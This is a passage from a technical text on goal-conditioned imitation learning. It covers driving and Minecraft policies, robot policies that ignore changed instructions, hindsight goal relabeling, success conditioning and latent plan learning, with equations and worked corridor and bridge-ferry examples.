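Memory and action chunks can keep a policy on a goal it happened to pick, but they don't let anyone choose the goal. A goal-conditioned policy, π(a|s,g), takes the goal as an extra input. Training one requires a goal label g_i for every recorded pair, and otherwise cloning works as before:

$$\hat{\pi} = \arg\min_{\pi} \; -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \pi(a_i \mid s_i, g_i).$$

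With enough data, the clone approaches π_g(a|s) instead of the mixture, because the label already identifies whose actions to copy.

Holding g fixed for a whole episode removes the redrawing of goals that made the corridor clone turn around. Suppose that a person's next action depends only on the state and the goal, and that people with every goal start in the same places. If someone draws a goal at the start of each run, with the same probabilities w_g as in the recordings, the clone produces a trajectory τ with probability

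$$P(\tau)=p_0(s_1)\sum_g w_g\prod_t \pi_g(a_t\mid s_t)\,P(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t).$$

The same expression describes the people, so the clone matches whole trajectories without memory. In the corridor, a clone that receives "right" steps right in every cell. It always takes a person who wants exit 4 to that exit, whereas the clone without a goal does so half the time.

This works only if someone supplies the goal g and the network uses it. Training pushes the network to use the goal only in states where it improves predictions, and in some datasets those are a small share of the states.

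### Turn commands and destinations

Codevilla and colleagues tested goal conditioning in a driving simulator. A person drove through a simulated town for two hours and pressed a button before each intersection to show the intended direction. The network learned to predict the driver's steering and acceleration from the camera image, the speed and the command (left, right, straight on, or follow the road). In the tests, a route planner with a map issued the commands, and the car had to reach a destination at least one kilometer away within a time limit. The table shows the results of 50 trips in each town.

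| Extra input (success rate, percent) | Training town | New town |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 26 |
| Vector pointing to the destination | 24 | 30 |
| Turn command | 78 | 52 |
| Turn command, with a separate branch of the network for each command | 88 | 64 |

In the training town, the network without a command drove 5.76 km between infractions, compared with 2.34 km for the best network with one, because it could take the easiest way through every intersection. Counting only infractions would therefore rank it higher, even though it was not told where to go.

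The vector to the destination was accurate at every moment but barely helped. If the destination is a kilometer to the northeast, the next turn could still be a left or a right, depending on streets that the camera doesn't show. Two drivers with the same vector at similar-looking junctions may turn different ways, so much of the original ambiguity remains. Codevilla and colleagues observed that a simple network doesn't learn by itself to convert such a vector into a sequence of turns. Their car eventually left the road while heading straight for the destination.

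A goal vector works much better when it points somewhere close. In *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Models* (Jaeger, Chitta and Geiger, 2023), a driving network completed 84 percent of its route on average when given points along the route about 30 meters apart, and 56 percent when given turn commands. The recorded driver always passed through the points, so the network learned to steer toward the next one, which brought the car back to the center of its lane after small errors. When the next point lay beyond a bend, steering toward it made the car cut the corner into the opposing lane. A destination a kilometer away is probably an extreme case of the same problem. The goal has to be close enough to determine the next action, so the planner supplying the points must already have found the route.

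The last two rows of Codevilla and colleagues' table differ only in how the command enters the network. The network can ignore a command supplied as a plain input beside the image, but not one that selects which of several final stages, or branches, produces the action. Wang, Ścibior and Wood (2019), in *Safer End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Conditional Imitation Learning and Command Augmentation*, repeated the comparison and got 56 percent for the plain input and 73 percent for branches. Adding some hand-written driving rules they had found in the published code raised the branched result to 84 percent, so part of the original 88 percent may come from those rules. Their own network, which generated the action from the command and a separate hidden variable representing the driver's state of mind, reached 88 percent without branches or rules. Branches also need a short, fixed list of commands,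 so they can't be used for instructions in ordinary language.

Later driving networks have often used commands poorly. In *Unveiling the Surprising Efficacy of Navigation Understanding in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Hua, Wang and colleagues (2026) removed or corrupted the commands given to a network called Transfuser. Its score hardly changed on NAVSIM, a benchmark that rates short plans made from moments in recorded drives, and removing the commands entirely raised the score. They attribute this to the command labels, which come from the recorded path rather than from the driver. A car going straight on at a roundabout is labeled "turn left" because it swings sideways, and a car changing lanes for a distant turn is labeled "go forward". Replacing these commands with the next 40 meters of the planned route and turn-by-turn directions raised the score from 84.0 to 85.5. The gain may be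 small because the plans cover only four seconds, and the car's position and speed already reveal much of what the driver was doing.

A policy can also fail to carry out a clear command. *LaWanle* (Gao, Gao et al., 2026) tested six leading driving models in simulators where a model's errors affect the situations it faces next. The models passed 36 percent of turns on average, and the best passed 68 percent. The most common failure was leaving the road or hitting something beside it. But two models failed mainly by not taking the turn at all, which happened on about a fifth of the turns in one simulator.

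### Captions and guidance in Minecraft

The team that trained a policy to imitate 70,000 hours of Minecraft video also tried to make it follow instructions. About 17,000 hours of the footage had captions, and players sometimes say what they are about to do. The team cut this footage into 30-second pieces, converted the captions around each piece into a list of numbers, and trained the policy further with those numbers as an extra input. They then ran 1,000 five-minute episodes for each of several instructions.

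The instructions had some effect: the agent traveled farther after "I'm going to explore" and collected more seeds, wood or dirt when the instruction mentioned them. But the team couldn't get it to pick flowers or hunt, and saw no convincing sign that asking for a house made it build one. When the agent had the materials for a stone pickaxe, it often made one even when told to make a wooden one. The team judged the steering too weak to be useful in practice. Captions are probably a poor substitute for goals, since much of what people say in a video has little to do with their next action, and a player can finish one project and start another within half a minute.

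*STEVE-1* (Lifshitz, Paster and colleagues, 2023) adapted a version of the same clone, using short video clips from later in each recording as goals. A second, small network translated written instructions into this kind of goal. Even so, the policy often behaved as it would have without a goal.

They fixed much of this with classifier-free guidance, a technique from image generation. During training they dropped the goal from the input 10 percent of the time, so that one network learned to act both with and without a goal. During play, the network computes its scores for the possible actions both ways and combines them:

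$$\text{logits}=(1+\lambda)\,f(h,g)-\lambda\,f(h).$$

The logits are the scores that the network converts into probabilities, h is the recent history, and λ sets the guidance strength. At λ = 0, the result is the ordinary goal-conditioned policy.

Bayes' rule shows what the formula does. A goal-conditioned policy is proportional to π(a|h) p(g|a,h), where the second factor is the probability that someone who took action a had goal g. The guided policy is proportional to

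$$\pi(a\mid h)\;p(g\mid a,h)^{1+\lambda},$$

so it counts the evidence that links an action to the goal 1 + λ times. Suppose that players in some situation chop a tree with probability 0.2 and otherwise walk on, and that players whose goal is wood chop with probability 0.3. The goal raises the odds of chopping from 0.25 to 0.43, a factor of 1.71. With λ = 5, the formula applies that factor five more times, and the policy chops with probability 0.86. If the goal had made no difference to the network's scores, no value of λ would have changed anything.

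In the game, guidance worked best at a λ of about 5 to 7, where the agent collected 7.5 times as much dirt and 15 times as much wood as at λ = 0. Stronger guidance gave worse results. The agent also collected more when the instruction was longer, averaging 9.2 blocks with "get dirt" and 26.7 with a string of five phrases about digging and collecting dirt. Compared with the caption-trained clone, the agent collected 4.4 times as much wood in episodes half as long.

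A guided policy no longer imitates anyone. In the example, people who want wood chop 30 percent of the time, while the policy chops 86 percent of the time. This is useful when the goal signal is weak, but the policy's distribution over whole trajectories no longer matches people's, and a large λ can favor actions that people rarely take.

### When the scene reveals the task

In Minecraft, the instruction was a weak signal competing with strong habits. Robot policies can also ignore instructions because the camera image already shows what the demonstrator was doing.

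*When Vision Overrides Language* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) studies vision-language-action policies, networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. On LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks, a policy called π0.5 succeeded 96.9 percent of the time with instructions and 51.7 percent without them. In the group of tasks that share a single scene, where the image doesn't show which task to do, it succeeded only 10.2 percent of the time without instructions. Fang and colleagues then gave the policy new instructions in familiar scenes. It carried out the new task in 13.2 percent of trials and the task from its training in 60.9 percent. A form of guidance that compares actions with and without the instruction raised the rate for the new task to 16.8 percent, or to 21.7 percent with a separately trained vision-only network.

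A policy can ignore the instruction with little increase in training loss when the image mostly determines what the instruction is. *APT* (2026) shows that the best policy that sees only the image has a training loss at most ε higher than the best policy that sees both, where ε is the entropy of the instruction given the image. If 99 of every 100 demonstrations in a scene have the same instruction, ε is 0.056, so ignoring the instruction adds at most 0.056 to the training loss per pair. In *LangForce* (2026), a policy trained without instructions succeeded on 44.6 percent of attempts at 24 simulated tabletop tasks, compared with 47.8 percent for one trained with them.

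An instruction can also become redundant partway through an episode. If everyone in the corridor starts in the middle cell, knowing the exit lowers the penalty there from 0.69 to zero. Everyone in cell 1 is heading left, so the goal adds no information there, and a clone can ignore it in that cell and still fit the data perfectly. If a user then changes the goal from left to right while the clone is in cell 1, the clone may still walk out of the left exit.

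When people start in all three inner cells, by contrast, a goal-conditioned clone has to use the goal in every cell to fit the data. The overlap between people with different goals makes a clone dither if it isn't given the goals, but it teaches a goal-conditioned clone to use them.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Escaping the instruction black hole of vision-language-action policies via optimal-transport wormholes*, prove a general version of this result. They define the committed region as the set of states in which the demonstrations leave no doubt about the instruction, that is, where p(g|s) is 1 for one goal and 0 for all others. From any policy, one can build a second that replaces whatever instruction it receives in a committed state with the one the state implies. The two policies have exactly the same training loss, because the recorded instruction in a committed state is always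 the one the state implies. But the second policy can't respond to a change of instruction in those states. More demonstrations of the same kind don't help, because none of them pairs a committed state with a different instruction.

The proposition shows only that the two policies tie. A network might learn from the early part of episodes that "cabinet" means moving toward the cabinet, and keep applying this later in them. Li and colleagues expect training to favor ignoring the instruction because networks tend to rely on the simplest cue that works, but that claim needs to be tested in experiments.

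In Li and colleagues' main test, two identical bowls stood on a stove and on a cabinet, and the instruction changed from one bowl to the other during the run. The policies π0 and π0.5 followed the change in all 80 trials when it came at the start, but in only 2 of 80 when it came 15 steps later. The gripper typically closed on the first bowl 20 to 40 steps after the later change. Li and colleagues also trained a simple classifier to guess the task from the policy's image features, without the instruction. Its guesses were no better than chance at the start, but at least 96 percent were right by step 10. The policies stopped following changes of instruction at about the same step. Their attention to the instruction hardly changed, so the words still reached the network but no longer altered its movements.

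The most convincing test compared new instructions that changed the object with ones that changed the destination. As the arm moves toward an object, the scene shows which object the demonstrator wanted, but it doesn't show the destination until the arm starts carrying the object there. The theory therefore predicts that a policy will stop following changes of object long before it stops following changes of destination. The table shows how often π0.5 followed each kind of change.

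| Step at which the instruction changed | To a different object | To a new destination for the same object |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 48 of 48 | 16 of 16 |
| 20 | 12 of 48 | 16 of 16 |
| 40 | 7 of 48 | 16 of 16 |
| 60 | 1 of 48 | 14 of 16 |

Li and colleagues tried to restore the effect of the instruction with guidance, which amplifies the difference between the policy's output under the new instruction and under the old one. This raised success only from 1.2 to 11.2 percent for changes that came after the policy had stopped responding but before it grasped the bowl. Nearly all the gain came from changes just after the policy stopped responding. Later on, the two outputs were almost the same, so there was little difference to amplify.

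The paper's main remedy is to move the arm to a pre-grasp position that it passed through in successful runs of the new task, then let the unchanged policy continue. The state now implies the new task, so the policy performs it even if it ignores the instruction. This worked in 93.1 percent of trials for both policies. A much simpler method, returning the arm to its starting pose and beginning again, worked in 90.0 percent of trials for π0.5 and 83.8 percent for π0. The elaborate calculation that gives the paper its title made almost no difference to the chosen position in these scenes.

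They also trained π0.5 further on about 600 simulated episodes, most with a change of instruction. Plain cloning on these data raised success to 87.5 percent, and a version that passed the instruction through a pointing mechanism reached 92.1 percent after a change to the data. This supports the proposition, since the episodes with changes paired different instructions with states that previously had only one. All the experiments were in simulation, with two closely related policies.

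*DeRail* (2026) reports more success with a method similar to guidance. The method finds other tasks whose recorded paths pass close to the gripper, computes the policy's action under each of their instructions, and pushes the actual action away from these, more strongly for closer paths. On one simulated benchmark, this raised π0.5's success from 5.8 to 54.6 percent when the instruction changed between steps 15 and 21. When it changed between steps 21 and 27, success reached only 14.2 percent. The tasks differ from Li and colleagues', so the figures aren't directly comparable, but in both studies the instruction's remaining influence faded as the run went on.

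Some changes of goal fail even if the policy uses the new instruction. In Wang, Feng and colleagues' *Causeway* (2026), robots that reliably completed a task from its usual starting states could fail when an earlier task had left the arm or objects somewhere unusual. If nobody in the recordings pursued goal g from state s, π_g(a|s) is undefined and the network has to extrapolate.

### Who chooses the goal, and when it may change

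An agent committed to a goal can still drop the goal when new information outweighs it, and a user's change of mind is normally such information. A robot that fetches the first bowl after the user has asked for the second behaves like Rao and Georgeff's single-minded agent, which doesn't drop an intention just because its goal has changed. But that agent's intention began with its own choice, while the robot is holding to a choice that its user has withdrawn.

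A user can choose the goal directly if the policy accepts precise enough goals. Cai, Mu and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Visuomotor Policy in Open Worlds via Cross-View Goal Alignment*, tested STEVE-1 on Minecraft tasks that require a particular object, such as killing the sheep in the right-hand pen rather than the one on the left. STEVE-1 succeeded less than 20 percent of the time on most of them. They trained an agent that instead receives an image with the target marked on it, which the user can take from their own viewpoint. In one demonstration, the agent found a hay bale hidden from its view behind a house.

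A planner can split a long goal into shorter ones. STEVE-1 almost never built a tower when asked directly, but it succeeded in half of the runs when Lifshitz and colleagues asked for dirt first and switched to the tower after a fixed time. The same method raised its success at making planks from nearly zero to 70 percent. Lifshitz and colleagues suggest having a language model give such instructions.

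Whatever supplies the goals then has to stick to the one it chose. Suppose a planner in the short corridor uses only the current cell, picks an exit with the clone's old probabilities, and picks again every two steps. The policy follows each instruction perfectly, but it turns around in 1 run out of 24, as often as the clone with two-step action chunks. A language model that keeps its plan in its context would avoid this, because its next choice can depend on its last one.

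The policy also has to respond when the planner changes the instruction. Li and colleagues note that systems that place a language model above the policy usually assume the policy will follow each new instruction. *SwitchVLA* (2025) describes a policy designed to do this, even when a user issues a new instruction partway through a task. It receives the previous and current instructions and an estimate of whether the robot is touching something, then either continues, reverses its recent actions, or moves on to the new task.

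The most important instruction for a policy to follow is the one to stop. In the *DeRail* experiments, the robot often failed to stop when told to "remain still" partway through a task, even after further training on that instruction. If the gripper was close to an object, it tended to grasp it anyway. Li and colleagues expect safety constraints to lose their effect in the same way if they become redundant during a run. A stop command should therefore act directly on the motors and not depend on the policy.

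Sometimes a policy should not follow an instruction, for example a command to turn left where there is no road. Wang, Ścibior and Wood separated the command that the car receives from the command that it executes. They copied recordings of ordinary lane driving, added false turn commands to the copies, and kept "stay in lane" as the command to execute. When they replaced 10 percent of the commands in their tests with wrong ones, the network trained on this data still reached its destination in 83 percent of trips in the training town. The other networks, including the branched one, did so in 13 to 19 percent.

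A car that refuses a command to turn looks the same from outside as one that ignores it, since both drive straight on. A tester can tell them apart by giving the same command at a junction where the turn is possible and seeing whether the car turns.

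## Relabeling recordings with the goals they reached

Training a goal-conditioned policy requires a goal for every recorded step, but most recordings of people don't include goals. Hindsight goal relabeling uses the states the person later reached as the goals. If a robot's gripper is empty at one moment and holds a block a second later, the recording shows a way to get from the first state to the second, whatever the operator intended.

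Cloning from relabeled recordings repeats four steps:

1. Pick a random stretch of a recording, called a window, with a length of κ steps.
2. Treat the last state of the window as the goal.
3. For each step in the window, compute the probability that the policy gives to the recorded action, given the current state and that goal.
4. Adjust the network to raise those probabilities.

For a window that starts at step t, training therefore minimizes

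$$-\frac{1}{\kappa}\sum_{i=t}^{t+\kappa-1}\log \pi(a_i\mid s_i,\;g=s_{t+\kappa}).$$

In the five-cell corridor, a window that covers the whole recording ends at an exit, so relabeling recovers the result of each person's coin toss exactly. A clone trained on these labels walks straight to whichever exit a user names.

### From missed shots to play

The idea became popular through *Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017). When a hockey player's shot passes to the right of the net, an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm learns little from the miss, but the same shot would have scored if the net had been further to the right. Andrychowicz and colleagues therefore stored each of an agent's attempts twice, once with the original goal and once with a goal it had reached, and recomputed the reward. This works because the goal affects what the agent does but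 not how the world responds. In one test, the agent had to turn one string of bits into another by flipping one bit at a time. A standard algorithm solved the task for strings of up to 13 bits, and with relabeling it solved strings of up to 50.

That algorithm still had to work out from the rewards which actions were good. Ghosh, Gupta and colleagues (2019) removed this step in *Learning to Reach Goals via Iterated Supervised Learning*. They treated every attempt as an expert demonstration of how to reach the state where it ended, and trained a policy to imitate it. They credit Kaelbling with the first relabeling, in 1993. Any state in an attempt can serve as a start and any later state as its goal, so an attempt with 50 states yields 1,225 examples. The policy also receives the number of steps left, and it succeeds if it is at the goal when time runs out. Arriving early earns no bonus, so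 a roundabout route counts as a perfect demonstration.

*Learning Latent Plans from Play* (Lynch, Khansari and colleagues, 2019) applied the same relabeling to recordings of people. An operator steered a simulated robot arm at a desk with a drawer, a sliding door, a block and three buttons, and did whatever they felt like. Nobody set tasks, cut the recordings into episodes or wrote labels. In the same amount of time, this play covered 4.2 times as many combinations of object positions as demonstrations of 18 set tasks, and 14.4 times as many as random movement. Lynch and colleagues call the four steps above play-supervised goal-conditioned behavioral cloning. A goal doesn't always determine the next action. For example, an operator can place, toss or bounce a ball into a cup. Lynch and colleagues added a learned plan variable to deal with this.

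Recordings for relabeling can also come from a clone acting without a goal. Dinyari, Sermanet and Lynch (2020), in *Learning to Play by Imitating Humans*, trained such a clone on 32 minutes of human play, let it play for ten hours and relabeled the recordings. A goal-conditioned policy with a plan variable succeeded on 65.6 percent of attempts at the 18 tasks when trained on the human play alone, and on 74.6 percent when the cloned play was added. Adding random movements instead made the policy worse, and adding cloned play from a smaller network lowered success to 54.2 percent. Relabeling requires only competent behavior, and the clone opened drawers and pressed buttons competently even though it had no particular goal.

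### Goals that change within one sequence

An ordinary relabeled window has one goal from start to finish, so a policy with memory can't learn from it what to do when its goal changes. Lifshitz and colleagues trained the Minecraft agent STEVE-1 with packed hindsight relabeling, which puts several goals into one training sequence.

The procedure takes a sequence of 640 steps, or 32 seconds of play. It starts at the first step, jumps ahead by a random number of steps between 15 and 200, marks the step where it lands, and repeats until it reaches the end. Every step between two marks receives the same goal, a numerical summary of a short clip at the later mark. The average jump is about 107 steps, so a sequence contains about six goals. The policy's input includes earlier frames and goals as well as the current ones, and it learns to act on a new goal while its memory still contains frames from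 the pursuit of the old one.

Lifshitz and colleagues also added examples of an agent dropping one task for another, to make STEVE-1 easier to steer. More than a quarter of their frames came from versions of the original Minecraft clone. At each step, there was a 1 in 1,000 chance that a different version took over and a 1 in 750 chance that the player spun around. At 20 steps per second, that averages to a switch every 50 seconds and a spin about every 37. These interruptions probably also weakened the link between a scene and what usually follows it, which a policy can rely on instead of its instructions.

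### Reached but not wanted

Lynch and colleagues describe play as deliberate. The operator pictures a state, chooses a way to reach it and carries it out. If this were always true, and each window ended when the operator reached that state, the relabeled goal would be the operator's real goal. But they also mention an operator who accidentally drops a block and picks it up again. If a window ends while the block is falling, the relabeled goal is a state the operator didn't intend.

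If a Minecraft player slips and falls into lava, a window that ends there teaches the policy how to get into lava. A user who never asks for lava may never see the result, but a planner that chooses among the states people usually reach next will sometimes choose lava. In *Imitating Past Successes can be Very Suboptimal*, Eysenbach, Udatha and colleagues (2022) tried counting some outcomes as failures for every goal, which helped when data were plentiful and hurt when they were scarce.

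Suppose a player who is building a house has finished half a wall when a friend calls them away. The relabeled goal is half a wall, and the recorded actions are a fair demonstration of how to build one. But they can't be used as examples of how to build a house, because no window in this recording ends with a house.

Lifshitz and colleagues ran into a small version of this problem. When they gave STEVE-1 a clip of a player hitting a block without breaking it, the agent avoided breaking blocks. The clip shows an intact block as the goal. Many of the clips they had automatically matched to written instructions were like this, so they replaced each one with a clip from eight steps later, by which time the block had usually broken. They chose the moments for relabeling at random, partly for simplicity, and suggest that later work could look for meaningful ones.

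By-products cause a milder problem. A player who tunnels toward iron also collects a lot of cobblestone, and digging is a good way to get it. But a policy that learns "get cobblestone" from this player may first walk down to the iron when it could just mine the rock at its feet.

Such detours survive relabeling in the corridor. Suppose we record the memoryless clone, including the runs in which it turns around, and label each run with the exit it reached. A policy trained on these runs and told "exit 4" always gets there. The old clone ends at exit 4 in 7 runs out of 8 from cell 3, and in 1 run out of 8 from cell 1. Among runs that pass through the middle cell and end at exit 4, the next step is therefore to the right 7 times out of 8. The new policy copies this, so from the middle it steps left, away from exit 4, 1 time in 8. Starting from the middle, it takes 8/3 steps on average, the same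 as the old clone, while people take 2.

Zhang and Stadie (2022), in *Understanding Hindsight Goal Relabeling from a Divergence Minimization Perspective*, point out that relabeled actions are often poor choices when the goal is more than one step away. In their experiments on relabeled data, Q-learning, which estimates how good each action is, beat cloning, and adding plain cloning to Q-learning made it worse. Cloning helped only when they limited it to actions that brought the agent closer to the goal according to the learned estimates. In the corridor, that filter would discard every step to the left and leave a policy that walks straight out.

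### The bridge and the ferry

Relabeling the recording of the player in the lava also distorts what the policy learns about other goals. If the player was trying to jump across, the failed jump counts as an example of reaching lava. The examples of reaching the far side then include only jumps that worked, so the policy never learns how risky the jump was.

Suppose travelers can go to an island by bridge or ferry. Ten percent take the bridge and arrive 90 percent of the time. The rest take the ferry and arrive 30 percent of the time, because it often turns back. Of 100 travelers, 9 arrive by bridge and 27 by ferry. A policy trained on the 36 trips that ended on the island takes the bridge with probability 9/36, or 25 percent, and arrives 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.3 = 45 percent of the time. A policy that always took the bridge would arrive 90 percent of the time. More recordings don't help, because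 the share of arrivals by bridge stays at a quarter.

The general rule, which Eysenbach and colleagues derive from Bayes' rule, is

$$\pi(a\mid s,g)=\pi(a\mid s)\,\frac{P(g\mid s,a)}{P(g\mid s)}.$$

Here π(a|s) is how often people took action a in state s, regardless of their goals, and P(g|s,a) is how often they ended at g after taking it. The relabeled policy multiplies π(a|s) by the action's success rate at reaching g, relative to the average for that state. For the bridge this factor is 0.9/0.36 = 2.5, but people took the bridge only 10 percent of the time, so its probability rises to only 25 percent.

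Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, proves that this update can't lower the success rate if the policy fits the data exactly. The size of the gain depends on how much success varies between the actions people took. In a problem with a single decision, the relative gain equals the variance of the success rates divided by the square of their average, which here is 0.0324/0.1296, or 25 percent, the rise from 36 to 45 percent. If two options succeed 49.5 and 50.5 percent of the time and people choose evenly, imitating the successes raises the success rate only from 50 to 50.005 percent. Russo remarks that the new policy imitates the actions behind lucky outcomes but "cannot re-create the luck". The theorem also shows that the gain equals a measure of how far the new policy has moved from the old one. This gives an easy check, because a relabeled policy that acts almost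 as it did before has gained almost nothing.

If the new policy makes its own trips and the next policy learns from those that reach the island, the odds of taking the bridge triple with each repetition.

| Policy | Takes the bridge (percent) | Reaches the island (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| Original travelers | 10 | 36 |
| After one round | 25 | 45 |
| After two | 50 | 60 |
| After three | 75 | 75 |
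| After four | 90 | 84 |

*On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization* (Brun and Sun, 2026) proves that under mild conditions the repeated update approaches the best policy that uses only actions people sometimes took. For single decisions, its bound guarantees a success rate within 5 points of the bridge's 90 percent after five rounds, and this example does take five. A tunnel that nobody ever tried would stay at probability zero. Each round also requires new trips, which a fixed collection of recordings can't supply. In the simplest cases, guidance at run time removes the need for new trips. With λ = 1, the guided policy takes the bridge half of the time, the same as after two rounds.

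Ghosh and colleagues prove that the problem disappears if every action has a fixed result and the data include every action in every situation, because the ideal relabeled policy is then also the best policy for reaching goals. When results depend on chance, they give only a lower bound on success, which loosens by up to 4T(T − 1)α², where T is the length of an episode and α is the largest difference between the new policy and the one that collected the data. With 50 steps and a difference of 1 percent, the bound can loosen by 0.98, almost the whole range between never and always succeeding.

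*You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) works out exactly which goals a relabeled policy can reliably achieve. Learning that someone achieved the goal must reveal nothing about how chance events turned out. "Take the ferry" meets this condition, but "reach the island" doesn't, because a ferry passenger who reached the island must have had good weather. In one example, a game offers a safe action that always pays 1 and a gamble that pays 1 half of the time but loses 2.5 on average. A policy asked for a payoff of 1 gambles a third of the time and loses 0.17 on average.

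Paster and colleagues sort recordings into groups that don't depend on luck, then label each recording with its group's average result. For the island, one group would contain everyone who took the bridge, with an average of 0.9, and the other everyone who took the ferry, with an average of 0.3. A policy asked for 0.9 takes the bridge. In practice a neural network has to find the groups, and it is trained against a second network that learns to predict the next state from the group. On tasks where the best possible average is 1, the method raised the score from −0.02 to 1.0 in the gambling game, from 0.8 to 0.99 in Connect Four against an opponent that played partly at random, and from 0.57 to 0.81 in the puzzle game 2048.

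### Learning from people who wanted something else

The island example assumed that every traveler wanted the same thing. Suppose instead that half want the island and always take the bridge, which gets them there 90 percent of the time. The other half want a boat ride and always take the ferry, which stops at the island 30 percent of the time. Of 100 travelers, 45 reach the island by bridge and 15 by ferry. The relabeled policy for "island" therefore takes the bridge 75 percent of the time, and it arrives 75 percent of the time. This is better than the 60 percent average for all travelers, so Russo's guarantee holds, but worse than the 90 percent for travelers who wanted the island.

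Eysenbach and colleagues trace this loss to a hidden averaging step. Relabeling first averages the actions of everyone who passed through a state, regardless of their goals, and only then favors the actions that led to the goal. They prove that the resulting policy can be worse than the policies that collected the data, and that repeating the process can make it worse still. Brun and Sun's result is consistent with this because it covers a single definition of success. The averaging is harmless when people with different goals visit different states, and it can help when they act alike. It hurts performance in states where goals conflict, which are the same states where an ordinary cloned policy switches between goals.

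Their correction trains a second clone without goals and uses it to divide the mixture back out:

$$\tilde\pi(a\mid s,g)\;\propto\;\frac{\pi(a\mid s,g)}{\pi(a\mid s)}\,\beta(a\mid s,g),$$

where β(a|s,g) is how the people or policies that were pursuing g acted. The ratio is 0.75/0.5 = 1.5 for the bridge and 0.25/0.5 = 0.5 for the ferry. Everyone who wanted the island took the bridge, so β gives the ferry no weight and the corrected policy always takes the bridge.

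On a standard set of goal-reaching tasks, the correction improved results by a median of only 3 percent. The median improvement rose to 149 percent when Eysenbach and colleagues skewed the data toward some actions, and to 62 percent when they skewed it toward some goals. They suspect that the standard tasks are accidentally easy because their data are spread so evenly. Recordings of people are rarely that even, so the uncorrected method probably does worse on them than the standard tasks suggest. But β is available only when the goal of each run is known, as it is when an agent practices on its own commands. Collections of web videos don't include this information.

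### Window length and commitment

Relabeling gives every step of every recording a goal with almost no extra work, but each goal lasts only as long as its window. Lifshitz and colleagues trained STEVE-1 with the longest jump between goals set to 100, 200, 300 or 400 steps. The agent performed best at about 200 steps, which is ten seconds of play, and worse beyond that. They suspect that longer windows might help with long tasks but add noise and make the agent worse at short ones.

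The noise follows from the formula for the relabeled policy. If turning left at some instant makes a state twenty seconds away 1 percent more likely than usual, the relabeled policy turns left only 1 percent more often when that state is its goal. A distant goal gives little information about any single key press, so the policy has little reason to use it. Long windows also contain more detours and more luck.

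Robot studies have used even shorter windows. Dinyari and colleagues drew theirs from 32 to 64 steps, or one to two seconds. This suited their 18 test tasks, whose 1,800 expert demonstrations averaged about three seconds each. Within that range, a fixed goal does produce something like commitment. Lynch and colleagues show a policy with a plan variable that failed twice to close a sliding door and succeeded on the third try. Its goal remained the picture of the closed door, so its task was the same after each failure. They credit the retries to the mistakes and recoveries in human play, which expert demonstrations would leave out.

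Building a house takes minutes, and something has to choose a new goal for the policy every few seconds. If the goal chooser doesn't keep track of the larger aim, the policy will go back and forth, like the walker in the corridor whose planner was given only the current cell. Relabeling teaches the policy to follow goals, but whatever chooses the goals has to keep them consistent over time.

Labels in words can apply for longer than a window, since "build a house" describes the player's goal from the first log to the roof. Lifshitz and colleagues describe two early methods that relabel recordings with vision-language models. DIAL fine-tunes such a model on recordings labeled by people and uses it to pick the best instruction from a list, while Sumers and colleagues ask a general model, Flamingo, questions about the recording. More recently, Yue and colleagues and *GameHorizon Suite* added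 instructions to game recordings, and some of those in *GameHorizon Suite* describe long-term strategies.

A model that watches the whole clip might recognize that a fall into lava was an accident, or that half a wall was the start of a house, which the last frame can't show. Its labels are still guesses, and their wording determines whether luck biases the policy. If the model labels a trip "go to the island", the bias toward the ferry returns. If it labels the trip "take the ferry", the policy learns something it can reliably do, and whoever gives the instructions chooses between the ferry and the bridge.

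## Latent plans inferred from the recordings

The instruction "Go to the island" doesn't specify a route, so a policy that follows it can still set off for the bridge and then turn back toward the ferry. The five-cell corridor has the same problem if both exits open onto one yard. Every recording then has the goal "yard", which doesn't indicate a direction. A goal-conditioned clone steps right with the same probabilities as the clone without a goal (1/4, 1/2 or 3/4, depending on its cell), and it still turns around in 3 runs out of 16.

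Cui, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *From Play to Policy*, tested policies in a driving simulator on a fork whose two branches led to the same place. A policy that could represent only one action for each situation and goal reached that place in 62 percent of trials, and a version that could represent several reached it in 98 percent. On a real robot in a toy kitchen, the first version succeeded in 13 of 50 trials and the second in 24 of 50. They did about equally well at opening the oven door, where the recorded movements varied little.

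The single-action version probably failed because it averaged the recorded actions, which a policy can avoid by choosing one of them. But choosing again at every step doesn't keep a policy on the route it chose. Cui and colleagues' policy has no plan, and it probably stayed on its branch because its input included a sequence of recent observations.

### How Play-LMP learns plans

Play-LMP (play-supervised latent motor plans), the method that Lynch and colleagues developed for play recordings, gives the policy a third input besides the state and the goal. This is the latent plan z, a list of numbers that should capture how the operator went about reaching the goal. Nobody labels the plans. Three networks learn them together from random windows of play:

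1. The training program picks a window of κ steps and treats its last state as the goal, as in ordinary relabeling.
2. A recognition encoder reads the whole window and outputs a normal distribution over plans that fit what the operator did.
3. A proposal encoder reads only the first and last states and outputs its own distribution, which should cover every way of getting from one to the other.
4. The program draws a plan from the recognition encoder's distribution, and the policy predicts each recorded action from the current state, the goal and that plan.

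Training adjusts all three networks to minimize

$$-\frac{1}{\kappa}\sum_{t}\log \pi(a_t\mid s_t,s_g,z)\;+\;\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(q(z\mid\tau)\,\|\,p(z\mid s_c,s_g)\big).$$

Here τ is the window, s_c is its first state, s_g is its last state, q is the recognition encoder's distribution, and p is the proposal encoder's. The first term rewards plans that help to predict the actions. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions, and it penalizes plans to which the proposal encoder gives low probability. The policy needs this term because the recognition encoder's input includes what happens later in the window, which isn't available when the robot is acting.

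We can compare the loss with and without plans in the corridor with the shared yard, setting β = 1 and summing the action penalties over each walk instead of averaging them. For a walk from the middle cell to the right exit, the clone without plans has a penalty of 0.69 for the first step and 0.29 for the second, or 0.98 in total. A policy with the plan "right" predicts both steps perfectly. The proposal encoder has no information about which way this person went and gives "right" a probability of 1/2, so the divergence is 0.69. Averaged over all walks, the totals are 1.21 without plans and 0.69 with them. The loss is lower with plans because it counts the choice of direction once instead of at every step. No method can get below 0.69, since people who start in the same cell split evenly between the exits.

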